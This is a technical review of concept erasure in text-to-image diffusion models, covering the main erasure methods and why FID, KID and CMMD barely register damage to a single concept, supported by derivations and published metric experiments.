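# Measuring preserved capability after concept erasure in diffusion models

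## What concept erasure changes in an image generator, and what it should leave alone

Concept erasure changes a text-to-image diffusion model, a program that draws pictures from written prompts, so that it no longer draws a chosen object, artistic style, person or kind of content. Developers want this because such models learn from enormous collections of web images and can therefore imitate living artists, produce nudity or put a celebrity's face into an invented scene. Erasure edits a finished model's weights, the numbers set during training, and often needs only the name of the thing to remove.

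The alternatives to concept erasure have drawbacks. Any user can switch off a safety filter once a model's code is public. Retraining on cleaned data is expensive and doesn't fully work. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) looked at Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of image generators. The makers of version 2.0 had filtered explicit images out of its training data and spent 150,000 GPU-hours on training, but it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for the older version 1.4.

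Concept erasure edits an image generator to remove a target concept. The generator is called the base model before the edit and the erased model after it. It is easy to check whether the erasure worked by prompting the erased model for the target concept and looking at the images. Checking whether it still draws everything else is much harder, because there is no complete list of what to test. Preserved capability is how well the erased model does everything except draw the target concept, compared with the base model.

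### From prompt and seed to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The denoising network starts from random noise, set by a number called the seed, and removes the noise over several dozen steps. It works on a compressed version of the image, which the decoder then expands into pixels.

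At each step the network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the sampling procedure removes some of it. The prompt enters this process through cross-attention layers. Each patch of the picture produces a query vector, and each token vector $c$ produces a key $W_k c$ and a value $W_v c$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned weight matrices. The layer compares each patch's query with all the keys and gives the patch an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. A patch that is turning into fur might receive mostly the value for "cat".

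Guidance then strengthens the prompt's influence. The network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\alpha$ is a number above 1, for instance 7.5. The same prompt, seed, weights and settings always produce the same picture. So if the base and erased models generate different pictures from the same prompt, seed and settings, the edit caused the difference.

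### How the methods erase

Most methods retrain some of the weights for a short while. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of the Gandikota and Materzyńska paper, keeps a frozen copy of the base model and pulls the new model's prediction for the target towards

$$\epsilon_{\text{base}}(\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{base}}(c) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(\varnothing)]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. This is guidance with the sign flipped: the prompt now pushes the picture away from what it names. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt mentions the target. ESD-u changes the other layers and acts whatever the prompt says.

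Other methods in this family differ in what they replace the target with or in which weights they change. Concept Ablation, from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), maps the target to a broader "anchor" concept, so that "Grumpy Cat" produces an ordinary cat. SDD, from *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), matches the prediction for the target to the prediction for an empty prompt and keeps a running average of the weights as the final model. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the image's attention to the target's tokens. SalUn, in Kim and Qi's description, finds the weights with the most influence on the target and updates only those. Scissorhands resets the weights most closely tied to the target and then retrains the model, while EraseDiff trains the model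 to denoise the target incorrectly, under a constraint meant to protect the rest. AdvUnlearn, from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), alternates between searching for prompts that bring the target back and training the text encoder against them. It also penalizes any departure from the base model on a set of prompts called a retain set.

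Closed-form methods skip the training and compute new weights from a formula. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaces $W_k$ and $W_v$ with the matrices that minimize

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

The first sum maps each concept to erase, $c_i$, to the old output of a substitute $c_i^*$, such as "art" for an artist's name. The second keeps the outputs for a list of preserved concepts where they were. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECE, which starts from a UCE edit, computes the vector that would now bring the target back, erases that vector as well, and repeats. This takes about three seconds. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines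 a closed-form edit with a small trained add-on for each target and merges the add-ons with a second formula, which lets it erase 100 concepts together.

Two methods in the later comparisons keep the original weights and attach new parts. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPM, which adds a very thin adapter to the network's layers and strengthens or weakens it according to how closely the prompt matches the target. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) puts a small trained eraser after each cross-attention layer and penalizes it for altering parts of the picture where the target is absent. Kim and Qi also list methods that intervene only during image generation, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, which adjusts guidance. These change no weights and appear mostly as baselines.

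### Why the damage spreads

Suppose someone erases "cat" and nothing in the edit mentions tigers. Tigers can change anyway, and a little algebra shows why. Take the plainest closed-form edit, the older method TIME that UCE generalizes, with one target vector $c$, a desired new output $v^*$, and a penalty $\lambda$ on the total change to the matrix. The solution works out as

$$W = W^{\text{old}} + \frac{(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^{T}}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}$$

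Now feed in the vector $d$ for "tiger". Its output shifts by

$$(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\,\frac{c \cdot d}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}$$

The shift has the same direction as the one for "cat", scaled by the overlap between the two vectors. If $d$ and $c$ have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and $\lambda$ is small, "tiger" moves about 0.8 times as far as "cat". Only a vector at an exact right angle to $c$ does not move. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues give a social example of the same effect, in which an edit that makes the model draw doctors as women may also make it draw teachers as women.

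Training these layers with gradients spreads damage in much the same way, because a plain gradient step on a matrix also adds a column vector times $c^T$. *All but One* (2023) reports that Concept Ablation's effect leaks to nearby concepts. UCE addresses this directly with a list of concepts to preserve, but someone has to identify which concepts to include.

The problem was worse in RECE, where erasing the recovered vector without any constraint made the edited model draw unrelated concepts badly. Gong and colleagues proved that erasing a zero vector would disturb nothing, so they added a penalty that keeps the recovered vector short.

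Erasing a concept can also damage others that share its words. Zhang and colleagues warn in the Forget-Me-Not paper that deleting the tokens of "Hillary Clinton" from the model's vocabulary could break "Bill Clinton". The text encoder also spreads a word's meaning to other tokens in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. A thorough erasure therefore has to change how the model treats the ordinary words around the target. The choice of denoising steps matters too. In the early steps a portrait is a vague face that could become anyone, so training that alters those steps to erase the actor Paul Walker can disturb other people called Paul. For this reason, MACE concentrates its training on later steps.

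Editing layers that don't read the prompt, as ESD-u does, spreads damage more widely still. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues found that using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh stripped his traits from many other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those styles nearly untouched. They also built ten ESD-u models, each with one easily recognized object class erased, and ran an image classifier on the pictures. Average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" caused the largest drop, from 75.8% to 49.4%. The other classes included golf balls and garbage trucks, so resemblance to the target can't fully explain the damage. The damage also depends partly on erasure strength. In a separate test on nudity, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity erased from 83% to 92%, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

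### What counts as damage

A neighboring concept is close to the target in meaning or appearance but should survive the erasure, such as tiger when the target is cat. A distant concept, such as teapot, has no evident relation to the target. Researchers set these borders themselves, and their choices differ. Kumari and colleagues erase Grumpy Cat and test whether other cat breeds survive. If they had erased "cat", those breeds would have been part of the target. Huang and colleagues treat a jeep as a car, so a jeep that still appears after the erasure of "car" is a failure. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) arranges objects in a hierarchy, so that when "car" is the target, "red car" must go and "bus" must stay.

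Erasure methods also need to be judged on what they preserve, because erasure alone is trivial to achieve. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasure or Erosion?* that a model that outputs only black images would erase perfectly and be useless. Some real methods come close to this. In the paper's tests, EraseDiff scored 100% on removing nudity across 200 prompts but drew a single requested object correctly only 5.6% of the time, against 92.5% for the base model.

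Erasure can damage a model without making it collapse. The model can lose neighboring concepts, as when Saha and colleagues erased "red car" and the model got worse at generating red buses. Image quality can also drop. While developing AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues combined ESD with adversarial training and no retain set, and images from harmless prompts became much less realistic.

An edited model can also follow prompts less faithfully even when each object still looks fine. Komaei Koma and colleagues gave the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog" to models edited only to remove nudity. Several models left out an object or put a color in the wrong place.

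The remaining kind is a picture that has changed but is still correct. After UCE erased 50 artists, the CLIP score (the similarity between an image and its prompt, as computed by a separate model, CLIP) was 31.22 on everyday captions, compared with 31.32 for the base model. But LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, was 0.22 between the edited and base models' images, up from 0.05 after one erasure.

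Papers differ on whether that last kind of change counts as damage. Lyu and colleagues count it against a method because, they argue, companies running image services don't want unpredictable changes. They call it "generation alteration" and reserve "concept erosion" for the loss of other concepts. Lu and colleagues use a criterion called specificity, the degree to which an erasure affects only its target. It requires the erased model's outputs on unrelated prompts to be distributed much like the base model's, so a different but equally good picture of a dog would pass. This standard seems closer to what most users would care about, though a large change does show how far an edit has reached, even when the picture is still good.

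### The parts of a test

A test of preserved capability starts with a choice of evaluation prompts, usually COCO captions, which are human-written descriptions of everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset. Tests of particular concepts more often use a template such as "an image of a" followed by the concept's name. The designer also has to decide how many images to generate per prompt and whether to use the same seeds for both models, so that they start from the same noise. Saha and colleagues generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts and gave the base and erased models identical seeds.

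Many tests also compare the new images with reference images, which can be real photographs or, as in Gong and colleagues' work, the base model's own output. These references set different standards, since the base model's images already differ from photographs.

The evaluation then needs a way to score the images. One option is a feature extractor, a network that reduces each image to a list of numbers. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), the field's standard distance between two sets of images, relies on one. Another option is a classifier, such as the ImageNet one in the ESD experiments, or a model that answers yes-or-no questions about an image. People can also score the images, as in the ESD paper, where 13 people rated whether pictures looked like the work of particular artists.

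These scores mean little without the base model's score for comparison. The classifier recognized a cassette player in only 15.6% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated when prompted for one. An erased model with that score would look badly damaged to anyone who hadn't tested the base model.

That version dates from 2022, and most published tests still use it as the base model. Saha and colleagues add versions 1.5 and 2.1, which are only slightly newer. The erasure methods don't always work on later designs. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), ESD is incompatible with the sampling procedure of Stable Diffusion 3. *Mosaic* (2026) had to adapt MACE to a network built from transformer layers, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules MACE out for autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece. Yet in October 2026, *Continual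 Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still used ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and RECE as baselines.

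## How FID, KID and CMMD are calculated, and how they respond to damage in one concept

FID, KID and CMMD each compare two sets of images and return one number. In an erasure study, the two sets are the erased model's images and the reference images. The scores compare the sets as wholes, without using the prompts or pairing individual images across the sets, so the effect of damage to one concept depends heavily on how much of the set that concept makes up.

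### FID step by step

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to compare GANs, an older type of image generator. The calculation first passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. The image's features are the 2,048 numbers in the network's last pooling layer, just before classification. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed in 2022 that crude resizing or image compression changes the features and therefore the score, as *TRIG* (2026) recounts.

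The next step is to compute the mean and covariance of the features in each set. The mean is a vector of 2,048 entries, each the average of one feature over all the images. The covariance matrix has 2,048 rows and columns and contains the variance of each feature across images and the covariance of each pair of features. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training dataset for the real set and 50,000 images for the generated set.

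FID then combines the two summaries:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those of the reference images. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. In the second, $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums the diagonal entries of a matrix, and $(CC_w)^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $CC_w$ when multiplied by itself. The second term is zero when the covariances are equal. With only one feature it reduces to $(s - s_w)^2$, the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

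Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the idea behind FID to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet and describes FID as the Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Loosely, this distance measures how far the points of one distribution must move to form the other, when the moves are chosen to minimize their average squared length. The FID formula gives the square of this distance, so doubling a shift in the mean quadruples the amount it adds to the score.

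Heusel and colleagues kept only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, and chose the Gaussian because it assumes the least beyond those two quantities. Inception features aren't Gaussian, however. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) notes that they are never negative and that typically about 2% are exactly zero. FID is still a valid distance between means and covariances, but it depends on nothing else about the two sets. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) proves that for any feature distribution that varies at all, there is a different distribution at an FID of zero from it.

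### What KID and CMMD change

*Demystifying MMD GANs* proposed KID as an alternative. KID keeps the Inception features but drops the Gaussian assumption and uses another distance, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This relies on a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two images' features are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = A_1 + A_2 - 2B$$

Here $A_1$ is the average of $k$ over all pairs of different images in the first set, and $A_2$ is the same average for the second set. $B$ is the average of $k$ over all pairs with one image from each set. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. KID's kernel is $k(x,y) = (x^{T}y/d + 1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features, 2,048.

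Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, multiplied out the cube to show what KID compares:

$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{3}{d}\|\Delta\mu\|^2 + \frac{3}{d^2}\|\Delta M_2\|^2 + \frac{1}{d^3}\|\Delta M_3\|^2$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two means, $\Delta M_2$ is the difference between the average products of two features, and $\Delta M_3$ is the difference between the average products of three. KID is therefore sensitive to skewness, unlike FID, though Chen notes that KID is also zero for sets that match in all three averages.

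CMMD changes the features as well. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, argue that Inception represents the varied content of modern text-to-image models poorly, that the Gaussian assumption is wrong and that FID needs too many images. Jayasumana and colleagues replace Inception with CLIP and use MMD with a Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

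The word "Gaussian" here describes only how similarity fades with distance, and CMMD assumes nothing about the distribution of the features. The kernel is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. According to Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, the score with a wide bandwidth is roughly $\|\Delta\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$, and differences in spread count for much less because they are divided by $\sigma^4$. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that a badly chosen bandwidth can greatly increase the number of images needed to detect a change.

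*CADMA* (2026) notes that all three scores also combine image quality and variety into a single number. A worse score after erasure therefore doesn't show whether the images lost quality or variety.

### Why the number of images matters

FID is above zero even between two random halves of the same photo collection, because two finite samples always differ a little in their means and covariances. FID cannot be negative, so averaging over many splits doesn't cancel this error.

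Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, worked out how large this error is. Suppose $I$ is the true value of a quantity that goes into FID, $G(I)$ is the resulting score, and an estimate from $N$ images is off by $\xi$. Then, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many such estimates,

$$\mathbb{E}[G(I+\xi)] \approx G(I) + \mathbb{E}[\xi]\,G'(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]\,G''(I)$$

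The errors average out to zero, so the middle term disappears. The squared errors don't average out, but they shrink in proportion to $1/N$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N] \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on the generator.

Chen's measurements show how large the error can be. Two sets of real photographs from the CIFAR dataset had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images each and 1.99 with 25,000 each. Both figures imply a $K$ of roughly 49,000. By the same rule, two such sets would score about 49 with 1,000 images each, 10 with 5,000, 5 with 10,000 and 1.6 with 30,000. The estimate for 1,000 images is the least certain, because the $1/N$ rule is less reliable with fewer images than features. $K$ will differ for other datasets, but their scores will also depend on sample size. If one paper reports an erased model's FID from 5,000 images and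 another reports a competing model's from 30,000, much of the gap may come from the sample size.

Using the same number of images for both models helps but doesn't make their FIDs fully comparable, because $K$ differs between generators. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of identical design and found that one had the better FID at some sample sizes and the other at larger ones. *Demystifying MMD GANs* gives an artificial example in which FID reliably ranks two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 images. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias, because scores vary little between runs. In Chong and Forsyth's tests, 50 runs on the generator StyleGAN gave an average of 4.33 with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The base and erased models are closely related, so their values of $K$ are probably similar. However, an erased model that produces less varied images would probably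 have a smaller $K$, which would bias the comparison in its favour.

Chong and Forsyth instead estimate $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$, the score that an unlimited number of images would produce. They generate 50,000 images, calculate FID on 15 random subsets of different sizes, from 5,000 images up to the full 50,000, and plot the scores against $1/N$, where $N$ is the subset size. The points lie close to a straight line, and extending it to $1/N = 0$ gives the estimate. In a test, the method accurately predicted FID at 100,000 images from a pool of 50,000.

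The method corrects for the limited number of generated images but treats the reference images as fixed. If an erasure study uses a few thousand images from the base model as the reference, their sampling error stays in the score.

KID doesn't need this correction. Its standard estimator never compares an image with itself, so its average is the same at any sample size. Individual estimates can be slightly negative. Because small samples still make KID noisier, *Demystifying MMD GANs* averaged 100 estimates from 1,000 images each. Jayasumana and colleagues also use an unbiased estimator for CMMD.

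### Why damage to one concept barely moves the score

An unbiased score can still be insensitive to the damage erasure causes. Suppose a share $p$ of the evaluation images shows tigers, and erasing "cat" ruins the tigers but leaves everything else unchanged. If the tigers' features move by $\delta$ on average, the mean of the whole set moves by only $p\delta$. FID squares this shift, so its first term is $p^2\|\delta\|^2$. If 1% of the images show tigers, this term is one ten-thousandth of its value for a set made up entirely of tigers.

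For KID and CMMD the dilution is exactly $p^2$, whatever the kernel. MMD can be written as the distance between two averages, one for each set, of a transformed version of the features. If $r$ is the average for the undamaged images, $c$ the average for the tigers before erasure and $c'$ their average afterwards, the difference between the two models is

$$[(1-p)r + pc] - [(1-p)r + pc'] = p(c - c')$$

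Squaring this gives $p^2$ times the MMD² between the tiger images before and after erasure. CMMD's kernel lies between 0 and 1, so the MMD² between any two sets is at most 2. Damage to 1% of the images can therefore add at most 0.0002 when the reference is the base model's own output.

FID's second term makes its dilution less regular, as an invented one-dimensional example shows. Each image has a single feature, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 across the base model's images. Erasure raises this feature by 5 units in 1% of the images and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean rises to 0.05, which contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The variance rises to $1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 25 = 1.2475$, so the standard deviation is about 1.117, which contributes $0.117^2 \approx 0.0137$. The total is about 0.016, compared with 25 if every image had moved by 5 units.

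An edit that moved every image by 0.127 units would also give an FID of 0.016, so FID alone can't distinguish a slight change to every image from severe damage to one image in a hundred.

The example becomes stranger when the reference is a set of photographs. Suppose the photographs have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25, so that the base model doesn't match them perfectly to begin with:

| Model | Mean | Variance | Distance from base model | Distance from photographs |
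|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1% of images moved up by 5 | 0.05 | 1.2475 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| 1% of images moved down by 5 | −0.05 | 1.2475 | 0.016 | 0.30 |
| All images moved up by 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 20.3 |

Ruining 1% of the pictures improves the score from 0.26 to 0.20 if they happen to move towards the photographs. If they move just as far the other way, the score worsens to 0.30. Writing $g$ for the gap between the photographs' mean and the base model's, the first term of FID becomes

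$$(g - p\delta)^2 = g^2 - 2pg\delta + p^2\delta^2$$

For a rare concept, the middle part is usually the largest change, and its sign depends on whether the damage shifts the images towards the photographs. In the example, the extra variance also improves the damaged model's score, because the photographs vary more than the base model's images. An erased model can therefore lose abilities and still have a better FID than its base model. Comparing its images with the base model's instead of with photographs prevents this, since the gap $g$ is then zero, but the dilution remains.

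The toy example is much simpler than a real test. Inception has 2,048 features, and real damage moves different images by different amounts in different directions. Pictures of tigers also cluster together, so the variance could fall instead of rising if erasure turned them into more ordinary pictures. The example has no sampling error, which in a real test could easily be larger than a change this small. It assumes that the other 99% of images stay the same, although Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing "French horn" damaged classes with no resemblance to it. The 1% is arbitrary, since a concept's real share depends on the evaluation prompts.

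FID also depends on how much the feature varies. If it had hardly varied in the base model's images, the same damage would have scored close to 0.25, about 15 times as much. FID can't be higher than that here, because 0.25 is the 1% share times the squared move of 25. A similar limit holds for any number of features. If each base image is paired with its erased counterpart, the average squared distance over all pairs is $p$ times the average squared distance that the damaged images moved. The pairing with the smallest average can't exceed that value. FID is at most this smallest average even when the features aren't Gaussian, a result that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski use in their own experiments. So for a concept in 1% of the images whose pictures all move by the same amount, FID against the base model is between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared distance those pictures moved.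 In the toy example it was about 1,500 times smaller.

The measurement closest to this situation used music. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski took samples of 780 folk tunes, represented by a music model's features, and displaced 2% of the points in one sample. They ran four kernel-based tests for a difference between the samples, including one with KID's kernel. No test detected the change in more than 2 of 20 runs, and the tests raised about as many false alarms on unaltered samples. The test with KID's kernel never detected the change. They kept the overall mean fixed, which removed the change these scores detect most easily, and the result may not carry over to images or to samples of tens of thousands. They didn't test CMMD. Still, they found that at this sample size KID responds mainly to shifts in the mean, even though its formula includes more. Damage to a small share of images shifts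 the mean only slightly.

### Defects inside a single picture

The calculations so far took the change in each image's features as given. That change can be small even when the fault is obvious to a person, because of how networks like Inception summarize a picture. Inception's last layers describe the image on a grid of 8 by 8 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each one. The pooling layer averages over the grid:

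$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}(x)$$

where $f_{i,j}$ is the description at one position, and $H$ and $W$ are the grid's height and width. Jia and colleagues argue that this averaging weakens the response to local faults. Suppose a mangled paw changes the description by $\Delta$ at 4 of the 64 positions. The image's features then move by only $\Delta/16$, and the squared distance is $\|\Delta\|^2/256$. If such paws appear in 1% of the images, the limit from the previous section shrinks to $\|\Delta\|^2/25{,}600$.

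This arithmetic probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, because each grid position takes in a large part of the picture, so a defect usually affects more than a few positions. But averaging also discards location, so shuffling the 64 descriptions around the grid does not change the result. This is a drawback for judging whether a model put the cup to the left of the book.

Jia and colleagues add that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, because a blurry dog should still be recognized as a dog. They argue that switching to CLIP features solves neither problem. They were promoting a rival score that doesn't pool the image into one vector, and their account of pooling fits Inception better than CLIP. CLIP combines the parts of an image using learned weights instead of a plain average, so some regions can count more than others. But CLIP is trained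 to match images to captions, and that training doesn't reward giving more weight to a mangled paw that no caption would mention.

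## Tests of FID on images with known damage

Several groups have tested FID outside erasure research on images of known quality. They damaged images by a controlled amount, or asked people which images looked better, and then checked whether FID changed in the right direction.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

Chen ran the most extreme of these tests, starting from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. Chen adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a separate set of 512 ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. In a repeat on CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the photographs 76.0. KID was practically zero for both sets in the ImageNet test, so it didn't distinguish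 the noise from the photographs either, although Chen had never optimized for it.

The photographs' score of 58.6 is sampling error, since 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. The noise also had an unfair advantage because Chen fitted it to the same images used for scoring. Erasure methods don't optimize against Inception, so an erased model is unlikely to reach a good FID this way. The experiment still shows that the mean and covariance of Inception features reveal little about what the pictures look like.

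Chen's proof that this blind spot always exists is short. Call the reference distribution $P$. If $P$ isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is a different distribution at an FID of zero. If $P$ is Gaussian, coin flips produce a different one. Start at the mean $\mu$. Along each principal direction $u_j$ of the features, with variance $\lambda_j$, step one standard deviation forwards or backwards at random:

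$$\mu + \sum_j \varepsilon_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,u_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j = \pm 1$$

The result has the same mean and covariance as $P$ but consists only of isolated points. With a single feature, every image would have a value of exactly −1 or +1, while the reference images would follow a bell curve around 0.

*Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that is easier to picture. Four round clusters of points start on top of one another and move apart, each shrinking just enough to keep the overall covariance fixed. The FID formula gives zero throughout, while MMD with a Gaussian kernel rises from 0 to 244.9.

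A mild form of the problem has appeared with a real generator. In the ImageNet tests in *TRIG*, the generator RAR-XXL had an FID of 1.482, slightly better than the 1.491 between two separate sets of real photographs, but its CMMD was about 150 times higher than that of the photographs.

### Distorted and unfinished pictures

Jayasumana and colleagues also tested damage that looks more like a generator's errors. They used a network called VQGAN to turn each image from Muse, a text-to-image model, into a grid of codes from a learned vocabulary. They then swapped each code for a random one with probability $p$ and rebuilt the image. At $p = 0.2$ the images were visibly worse, but FID against 30,000 COCO photographs improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Images from Stable Diffusion gave the same result. The reference photographs may partly explain this, since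 *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* reports that FID can worsen as samples improve when the reference images are widely spread.

Jayasumana and colleagues compared image-quality metrics with human judgment by running Muse at two lengths. The full version used 24 steps for the base image and 8 to enlarge it, and the shortened version used 20 and 3. Both used the same seeds and the same 1,633 prompts, and three people judged each pair of images. The raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of pairs and the shortened one in 6.9%. FID, where lower is better, was 21.40 for the full version and 18.42 for the shortened one, the reverse of the raters' preference. KID and the extrapolated $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ also ranked the shortened version better, so the error didn't come from the number of images. CMMD, where lower is also better, matched the raters, at 0.721 for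 the full version and 0.951 for the shortened one.

This result comes from one pair of models, and the group that reported it was proposing CMMD as a replacement for FID. Still, the raters were nearly unanimous, and FID favored the model they liked less by three points. When an erasure study uses photographs as its reference, a gap of a point or two between two edited models is therefore weak evidence about which one produces better pictures.

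Jayasumana and colleagues found a similar but subtler effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Over the last two of 100 denoising steps, FID got worse while CMMD kept improving. Images from those steps hardly differ, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with raters.

CMMD did better in all these tests, but every one of them changed the whole image set. It has very little room to register damage to a single concept. Jayasumana and colleagues use CLIP vectors of length 1, a bandwidth of 10, and a final multiplication by 1,000 to make the values readable. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the kernel never falls below $\exp(-4/200) \approx 0.980$, and the published score can't exceed

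$$1000 \times 2 \times (1 - 0.980) \approx 40$$

When the base model's own output is the reference, ruining 1% of the images can add at most 0.004 to FID, because the effect is diluted by a factor of $p^2$, where $p$ is now the share of damaged images. The FID gap between the two versions of Muse was 0.23.

### What the features respond to

Jayasumana and colleagues attribute FID's errors to both the Inception features and the Gaussian formula. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, attributes them mostly to the features. The study collected 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generators. Participants saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. The share of wrong answers measures realism, because people mistake convincing generated images for photographs.

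If FID tracked realism, this error rate would rise steadily as FID improved. Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between the error rate and any common score computed from Inception features, except on the simple CIFAR-10 dataset. People usually mistook diffusion models' images for real ones most often, yet GANs often had the better FID. FID also rewards variety, which a person looking at single images can't judge, but variety doesn't seem to explain GigaGAN's score. Its images varied less within each class than those of most of the diffusion models, and it still got a better FID than they did.

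Stein and colleagues then replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, and the Fréchet distance agreed much better with people's judgments. A large version of CLIP, similar to the one CMMD uses, also agreed with people far better than Inception did. With any given network, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolated form and a kernel distance like KID ranked the generators almost identically. The Gaussian formula therefore did little harm on these real generators, although in theory it can miss some differences between sets of images.

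The bias against diffusion models matters less in erasure, where the base and erased models are usually the same network with slightly different weights. The participants also judged only realism, so a convincing photograph of a dog would have passed even if the prompt had asked for a tiger.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, studied what Inception responds to by improving FID without changing any images. They generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, tuned a weight for each image to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 images according to those weights. FID fell by 42% to 72% on five datasets, with the largest drop, from 12.96 to 3.59, on pictures of places. The selected images looked no better than the rest, and a Fréchet distance on CLIP features fell by only 4% to 11%. The method worked just as well on KID.

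FID compares two sets of images using features from the layer just before Inception's ImageNet classification output, so much of the score depends on whether the sets contain the same mix of ImageNet categories. ImageNet has no category for people, and on portraits Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the regions with the most influence on FID were usually outside the face, on objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

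This is a drawback when testing whether erasing one celebrity has damaged other people's faces. It probably also makes FID more sensitive to some kinds of damage than others. If an erased model draws a dog when asked for a tiger, the mix of categories changes, but if it draws a tiger with five legs, Inception may well still classify it as a tiger.

FID can also change a lot when images change in ways people barely see. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank one set of face photographs in two ways, once with proper smoothing before discarding pixels and once with the method built into popular FID code, which discarded pixels without proper smoothing. The FID between the two copies should have been about zero but was 4.3. Saving the photographs as JPEG files at quality 75 gave an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals,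 although the two looked the same. For comparison, the generator StyleGAN2 scored about 3 on that dataset.

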